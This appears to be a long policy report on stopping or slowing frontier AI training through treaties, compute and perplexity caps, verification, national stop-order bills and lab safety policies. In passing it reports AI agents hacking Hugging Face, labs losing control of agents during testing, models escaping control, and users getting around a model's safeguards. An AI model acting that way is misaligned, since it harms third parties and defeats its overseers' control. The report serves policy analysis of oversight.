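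The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The authors suggest several conditions for lifting them: alignment researchers with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Meeting the conditions might take decades. Because the council acts by consensus, either founding member could presumably block an end to the halt, so the draft does not resolve the worry that a pause could last as long as one large power objected to ending it.

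### What the compute limits allow

To apply the limits, an inspector needs to estimate a run's computation before it starts. For a standard language model the usual approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments the model learns from). The 6 comes from the way training works. When the model processes a token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N counts only the parameters in use.

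Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

This run is right at the draft's upper limit. An H100 has a theoretical speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, but chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 1,000 of them perform 4 × 10^17 and finish the run in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

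The same arithmetic gives the time needed to reach each of the draft's thresholds.

| Threshold | Rule for runs above it | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor | 7 hours | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 3 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 29 days | 5 years |

The chip rule helps enforce the training limits. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach the top threshold, which makes cheating at that scale impractical. The same person could cross the lower thresholds much sooner, passing 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks without telling anyone and breaking the rule on existing models in about six months. To discourage cheats from splitting a large run between many small clusters, the draft also limits each cluster's memory and treats chips that work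 together over a network as one cluster.

These limits are strict by recent standards. PauseAI's plan uses 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit, as one of its tests for whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4. Scher and colleagues list two openly available models that would exceed their cap: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because they expected the same amount of computation to produce more capable models by the time a treaty took effect.

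### Why a fixed cap loosens

Training methods improve, so developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the requirement falls threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 27 times as much computation, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, with the original methods. To keep capability from rising, regulators would have to cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 over those three years.

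The chip rule would weaken in the same way. To give the same protection after three years, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to 0.6 of one H100. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips, and eventually for home computers. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research. It is a strong reason if the halt lasts decades, but some loosening could be acceptable in a pause of a year or two.

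Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Treaty members would get little warning of the next jump.

A cap on pretraining alone would also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a trained model attempts problems and developers reward its successes. Developers use this stage to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that an earlier acceleration roughly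 coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but a cap that excluded it would probably miss much of the recent progress.

The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, which closes part of this gap. Its compute is harder to measure than that of pretraining, because the model may generate many attempts that developers discard. An inspector who applied 6ND only to the text the model learned from would miss the compute used to generate the rest. Reasoning models also do better when they use more compute on a problem, and that compute is used after training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could weaken their approach, which depends on large training runs remaining the main route to dangerous systems.

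Automated research could weaken it faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. As Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. This estimate is for overall capability, so it can't simply be applied to training efficiency. But if efficiency also began improving twice as fast, it would grow 729-fold (3^6) in three years instead of 27-fold (3^3).

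A cap on training would not stop people from using existing models for this research. Scher and colleagues wanted countries to act before anyone had built an AI that could substantially automate AI development. After that, they wrote, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would require more invasive checks. If METR's estimate is roughly right, an agreement negotiated now would probably need controls on use from the start.

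### AI 2040: slowing down instead of stopping

The AI Futures Project, the research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers a treaty that lets development continue slowly. Its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends this approach, which the group calls Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes Plan A as an arms-control deal that slows the race while research on aligning and controlling AI moves forward. The group contrasts it with Plan S, a complete and permanent pause. One argument against Plan S is that any global pause will eventually break down, which could leave the world back where it started.

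Plan A needs less central authority than the MIRI treaty. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check what those companies were doing. No global regulator would approve training runs. The agreement would begin with the United States and China, and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

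The two plans also prepare for failure differently. MIRI worries that a country could withdraw from the treaty and use its remaining chips to build superintelligence quickly. It considered getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, which might force such a country to spend a decade rebuilding, but decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI. Plan A would let countries build more data centres, provided that a rival could destroy the new capacity if the deal collapsed. The rival might hold a kill switch, or the data centres might be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. Either arrangement would reduce the reward for breaking the agreement, but each government would have to let its main rival hold a means of disabling valuable infrastructure.

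Their biggest practical disagreement is over how much cheating a treaty can tolerate. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. It argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the visible projects. That argument assumes the visible projects continue to advance. Under a complete halt, even a slow secret project could eventually overtake them.

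The remaining 1% might also be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the world had ten million H100-equivalents. One percent would be 100,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's 10^24 FLOP limit in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues therefore care about the absolute number of hidden chips and want intelligence agencies to look for them. A slowdown can tolerate more hidden computing power than a halt can, at least while the open projects stay ahead. It also accepts the risks of continuing to build more capable systems, which the halt is meant to avoid.

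### Checking compliance

No single method would show a government that its rivals were complying, so verification plans combine several in the hope that one will detect cheating that another misses.

Inspectors could sensibly start with chip supply records, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. They could count chips as they left the factory and track each sale. The records would miss chips sold before tracking began, and smugglers would try to evade it afterwards. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register for existing chips because some owners would refuse to join, and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Even a complete register would show only where the chips were, so inspectors would need other ways to find out how they were being used.

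Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a great deal of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. A country that suspected an undeclared site could ask for an inspection at short notice, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Power monitoring could help to find a secret frontier data centre, but probably not a month-long run at 10^24 FLOP, which is near MIRI's limit. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the 1,000 chips in the earlier example would use up to about 0.7 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. An ordinary industrial building could use as much.

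Once inside, inspectors could compare the code and data with what the developer had declared, but they would also see some of its most valuable secrets. The MIRI draft lets them examine the material under supervision and forbids them to take data or storage devices away. These rules protect the developer against simple copying, but not against an expert remembering a good idea. Either government's inspectors could also obstruct a rival's legitimate work by refusing to approve a run.

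On-chip mechanisms might reduce the need for inspectors. A chip could keep a secure record of its work or be designed not to run in an unauthorised cluster, and a remote inspector could check whether its owner was training a model or only running one. Plan A estimates that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. MIRI researchers were more cautious in 2025, judging these methods to be at an early stage and expecting inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips. Owners of existing chips could also refuse to install a software update, so inspectors would still have to find those chips first.

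People can reveal things that equipment cannot, such as a breakthrough in a small experiment. An employee might report a forbidden project, and regular interviews might expose researchers who had moved into secret work. The MIRI draft relies heavily on such methods to enforce its research limits, because a better algorithm may leave no trace in chip records or electricity use. These methods would be weakest where the state itself ran the secret project and could punish anyone who talked, and even in freer countries they would depend on legal protection. Automation would also weaken them, because if a few people direct AI systems that do the work of hundreds, far fewer people know about the project and could expose it.

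Together, these methods could make it difficult for a large country to hide a frontier project that needed tens of thousands of chips. They are much less likely to reveal a small project that uses better algorithms. A treaty meant to cover both would need the research limits, which are the hardest part to check.

### Measuring the model instead of the computation

A limit based on what a model can do would avoid some of these problems. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but say that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Pachocki suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that developers agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, a measure that falls between computation and ability.

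Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a document. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it does this on text that developers kept out of the training data. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over all the tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.99 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76, that number falls to about 2.1.

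OpenAI published its models' scores on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. With a model at about 0.76, the company began to get solutions to open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on a first limit and cross it only after reaching a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous intentions.

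Recent scores show that such a limit could quickly become relevant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken the company almost three years at the earlier rate, but would take less than five months at the recent one. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

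A perplexity limit has one large advantage over a fixed FLOP cap, which is that it would not loosen as pretraining algorithms improve. A better algorithm lowers a model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, with the same amount of computation. Inspectors could also follow the loss during training and stop the run before it crossed the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure and called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own scores. He quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who considered perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit under many plans for pacing AI.

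But perplexity misses the capability gained through reinforcement learning and reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. A limit on loss alone would have missed almost all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning adds greatly to capability without reducing perplexity, and he wants the limits to include other measurements, but he hasn't specified which.

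Comparing companies is difficult too. Labs divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Measuring loss per character would help with this, but not with differences in training data. A lab whose model had seen more code like OpenAI's would score better on OpenAI's test without necessarily having a more capable model. A shared limit would need test material that no lab had trained on, probably held by an independent body. Mowshowitz suggests starting with the trend inside each company, which is already useful for judging the speed of progress.

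It is also unclear where a safe limit would lie. Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero, but no one knows how low it can go. As models approach that floor, small improvements in loss may correspond to larger gains in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend in OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, partly because the test set is small.

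The proposal still needed other companies' agreement. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI's post nor the press report available to it described another developer agreeing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether Anthropic and developers who release their models' weights would accept the cap. Perplexity would be most useful alongside a compute limit and tests of the finished model, because it can reveal progress that the compute limit misses. A perplexity cap alone would push developers towards methods that perplexity doesn't measure.

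### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun talks about AI risk but have not agreed to limit AI development. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the talks are not necessarily limited to systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quoted the Chinese version, which called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

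In a speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Each country would also be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he planned to advance the dialogue when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

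That meeting took place on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* said officials were expected to define the details of the incident channel in the following days. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate November session promised in September.

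An incident channel and shared testing methods resemble the early confidence-building stage that MIRI suggests. They could help officials learn which tests the other side trusts and whom to call in an emergency. They don't require either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors or cancel a training run.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to prevent risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump said that AI needed careful watching but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology. Trump's objection to global regulation makes MIRI's international technical body an especially unlikely starting point. Plan A avoids that objection by having each government regulate its own companies, but it would still require Trump to accept a slowdown.

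Chips are an immediate obstacle to either plan because each government would have to reveal where its chips were while fighting over who could have them. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology shortly before the summit, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

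## How national law and company rules could stop a training run

Without a treaty, only a government acting under its own laws or the company doing the training can order a training run to stop. As of early December 2026, neither the US federal government nor the European Union has a law written for that purpose. Officials who want to stop a run have to adapt rules about product sales, exports or public nuisances. The labs' own policies leave the decision to their executives.

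### What governments can do today

The European Union has the most explicit powers, though they apply mainly to selling a model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict sales of the model in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

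The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission would therefore struggle to stop a lab from finishing a training run in California and using the model internally. Its main leverage is the threat that the lab could lose its European customers. Lab staff contribute by writing the risk assessments that the Commission reads. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, though this protection is clearer for an employee in Dublin than for one in San Francisco.

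American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are mainly transparency laws. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 explained that the bill requires large developers to publish a safety framework and that they can face fines if they break its commitments. Even if a report under one of these laws is alarming, officials would need some other legal authority to stop the lab.

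State courts could stop a training run because they can order a defendant to stop harmful conduct. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance and make it change its practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, so a court order to change its practices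 matters far more than the fine.

Other plaintiffs have asked for more. Eight states want courts to bar OpenAI from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure they are aligned, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Sostav reported in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* that Public Citizen and other nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to suspend further development. The California case is still at the allegation stage. If it goes to trial, what staff wrote about the risks at the time could become evidence, even if they never meant to speak publicly.

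The federal government has already taken frontier models offline once. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and within hours two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable, the Miami Herald reported. The letter required US approval before foreign nationals could use either model. Officials had found that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export-control law. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

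The June order shows that the US government can act within hours. But the order restricted the use of finished models, and nobody has tested whether export controls could stop an American company from training a new one on its own premises.

### Two ways to write a stop order

Two proposals from 2026 would create a dedicated power to stop a training run. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The table draws on *Congress moves at tech pace*, a reading of the FRONTIER Act by a writer at the Canary Institute; CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*; and an analysis of the leaked Anthropic draft by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast.

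| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | The Commerce Secretary, by written finding | A federal judge in Washington, DC, at the Commerce Secretary's request |
| What it can stop | Development, release and internal use | Development, release and internal use |
| Harm that counts | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
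| Proof | Imminent risk, with the burden on the government at a fast hearing | Imminent risk, with an account of how and when the harm would occur, and proof that no milder measure would work |
| How long it lasts | 45 days at first, then 90, renewable on a fresh finding | 45 days, after which the government must prove its case again |
| State laws it overrides | Those on transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Those on the same subjects, and perhaps state powers to halt a model |

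The last row includes "perhaps" because of an error in the leaked draft. The draft lists the power to halt a model among the powers states would lose, but that clause is not connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law. Wiblin reads the draft as an attempt to take that power away. If that reading is right, the bill could block the kind of order that California and the eight other states are seeking.

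Both bills depend on someone telling the Commerce Department that a model is dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers, roughly five companies, must hire licensed outside assessors, who have 72 hours to refer a catastrophic risk to the department. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but nobody has to pass those reports to the Secretary, and the department gets no power to demand documents. Anthropic's draft also gives evaluators 72 hours, starting at the end of their assessment. An employee who tells the assessor about a worrying test result could therefore start the process that leads to a halt.

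The FRONTIER Act creates a confidential channel for employees to report incidents but does not protect the jobs of those who use it. The sponsors dropped the strong whistleblower protections in an earlier discussion draft before introducing the bill. Anthropic's draft is better for staff on this point because it would require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

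Other proposals would help in limited ways. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to keep a working method of shutting their systems down. This would help because a stop order is of little use if the company cannot carry it out.

### A 10% chance of catastrophe next year

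Wiblin asks what would happen if there were a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the coming year. Suppose a lab's safety team and its outside evaluator both reached that figure for the lab's next model. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected toll would be 800 million deaths, far above the threshold of 50 in either bill.

Both bills, however, ask whether the danger is imminent. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of catastrophe in any one 45-day period is

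1 − 0.9^(45/365) ≈ 1.3%

A lawyer for the lab could argue that a harm with a 1.3% chance of happening before the order expires is not imminent. The government could answer that a danger this large justifies action at a much lower probability than a smaller one would. Both arguments are plausible, and a bill that sets no probability threshold leaves the choice to whoever applies it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary is the first to decide whether to stop a run. A Secretary who took the estimate seriously could sign a finding, stop the run for 45 days and defend the decision at the hearing. The bill never requires the Secretary to act, so one who didn't believe the estimate could ignore it. Keeping the run stopped for a full year would take the initial 45-day order, a 90-day order and three renewals.

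Anthropic's draft would make a halt much less likely. The Secretary would have to persuade a judge before anything stopped, and the judge would give no special weight to the department's view. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a 10% risk would count as "present or impending" under the draft. The government would also need to explain how the model would cause the catastrophe and when. An estimate based on expert judgement and strange behaviour in tests might be reasonable without including a date. A year-long halt would require eight renewals, and the government would have to prove its case again each time.

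Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft tells the court to consider how a halt would hurt the developer, but not to weigh the danger of letting the developer continue. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects Calvin's and other early reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and noted that a company might want a narrow shutdown power if it did not trust the president to use a broad one responsibly.

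Anthropic had reason for that distrust after June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, defended the courts' role as protection against abuse and compared the proposal to existing emergency powers over workplace safety and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He wants a model taken down immediately and the case argued afterwards. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that a halt would not depend on one federal official. This seems the better answer to the fear of a hostile White House, since it also keeps a judge involved.

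As the test case shows, a risk assessment that gives only a figure of 10% would do little under either bill. It would be far more useful to a regulator if the staff who write it also described the most likely path to disaster, when the danger would begin, and which milder safeguards the team had tried and why they were not enough.

### Amodei's reply and his five elements

After criticising the draft, Calvin listed nine Anthropic actions that he thought conflicted with its call for a slower pace, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, the weaker scaling policy and the draft bill itself. Amodei replied at length in October. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said that the computing purchases and similar items were ordinary business, accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and listed decisions that had cost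 it money, such as its unusually strict safeguards against biological weapons. His main argument was that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, sets out five elements that he thinks any federal law should contain. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could, subject to a defined process, block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside each company. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor. Finally, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before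 advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The second element would handle the 10% case much better than the leaked draft, because a risk can be "unacceptable" without being "imminent". A regulator could reasonably find a one-in-ten chance of extinction unacceptable even if nobody could say when it would happen. Much would still depend on how Congress wrote the process. The first element would also involve staff earlier, since those assessing the risks would have to finish their work before the run began, when stopping would be least disruptive.

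Amodei also retreated on state law. He wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but doubted that the required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. It bars for 14 days any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models, except for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article quoted Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Representative Greg Casar, who is sponsoring the superintelligence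 ban with Sanders, said that slowing down was not enough.

None of this is close to becoming law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November elections. He thinks a strong bill could probably get the 60 votes it would normally need in the Senate. But Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

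### Company rules and the decision to stop

The labs' own policies were supposed to make a pause less dependent on politics. In an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous ability in advance and commits to what it will do if a model acquires it. Staff test each new model for that ability, giving the model tools and repeated attempts so that they do not underestimate it. If they cannot rule the ability out, the company must have certain safeguards ready, such as better protection for the model's weights. If the safeguards are not ready, it has to hold the model back or stop training.

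Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 followed this design. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when the company could not show that the risks were under control. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports. The change reflects Karnofsky's worries about less careful rivals and unreachable security targets, and Amodei has defended it as necessary for flexibility.

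Those reasons are serious, but the change removes the commitment when it would matter most. A company with a long lead can pause without losing it and needs no rule to make it do so. The old promise was valuable because it might have held when a rival was close behind. Amodei now says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise depends on what its leaders conclude, and no test result would trigger it.

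State law does not fill the gap. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its scaling policy. Calvin says the framework contains no binding provisions on the internal use of models. California can fine a company for breaking the published commitments that the law covers, so it has a reason to promise less in the legal document than in the voluntary one.

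The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still has a trigger for halting development. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is AI sustaining five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months. At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

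OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can also end the halt. Staff test the model and report on its abilities and safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews their reports and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, and in September it gave the model it was preparing a Critical rating for cybersecurity and began a restricted release, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

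At both companies, safety staff can supply the finding that justifies a pause but cannot order one. They have the most influence when they choose the tests and write down what result would count as dangerous before the tests are run, because executives have a strong incentive to question a threshold once a model has crossed it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators could make it harder for executives to ignore such a finding. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each frontier lab give a permanent outside team nearly the same access as an employee, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do so. The evaluators would examine training methods as well as finished models, so they might notice a problem during a run. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, as Amodei put it in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's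 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The labs have only partly kept the promise. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that they were letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access, because they wanted to protect their intellectual property and found the arrangement expensive and annoying. In a separate post, he described OpenAI's programme as "at least some form of" embedded evaluation. Limited access still helps, but an evaluator who cannot see the details of a training method may miss the danger it creates.

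The evaluators' independence is also a problem. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An assessor earning $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy. The article also criticises personal and financial ties between Anthropic and METR, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Bullock objected that the leaked draft would require evaluators to register with the government but not to hold a licence. He expected them to compete by offering labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, which would at least let the government remove bad ones.

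Evaluators could not stop a training run, even in a well-run programme. Depending on their contract, they could report to the company's leaders, the public or a regulator. But no US regulator has a dedicated power to act on such a report, and the voluntary White House accord of September, which calls for outside auditors, did not change that. Employees can still make evaluators much more effective by telling them which experiments to ask about and which results a summary leaves out. This may be the most useful new channel of 2026 for someone who wants to raise a concern without going to the press, provided the company lets staff speak to evaluators privately.

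### Why the labs cannot simply agree to slow down

In his September plan, Amodei also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The challenge comes from antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts usually treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its effects. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might see the delay as three rivals keeping better products from their customers. The companies could face criminal fines, and customers could sue for triple damages.

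Safety motives would be a weak defence under antitrust law for labs that agreed to pause. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A lab arguing that competition in AI is unsafe would be making a similar case. Critics who warn that pacing could create a cartel also have a point, since a pause agreed among the leading labs could protect them from newer companies.

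Some forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Companies can usually share safety research, warn one another about incidents and develop common tests, because courts weigh the benefits of such work against any harm to competition. Each company would still decide for itself when to train. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered the labs legal advice on safety cooperation in November.

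To carry out an actual slowdown together, the companies would want government protection from antitrust claims. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it would challenge a plan, but the letter would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. The Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but using it would require cooperation from an administration that opposes slowing down. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption or impose the same limit on every lab. Imposing a limit is simpler, because companies obeying a legal waiting period don't need an agreement with one another, and a regulator can include developers that would never have joined one.

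A company might also announce publicly that it will pause if its rivals do. This avoids a secret deal, but US regulators have sometimes treated such public offers as invitations to collude. A statement addressed to lawmakers would be safer than one that proposed terms to competitors.

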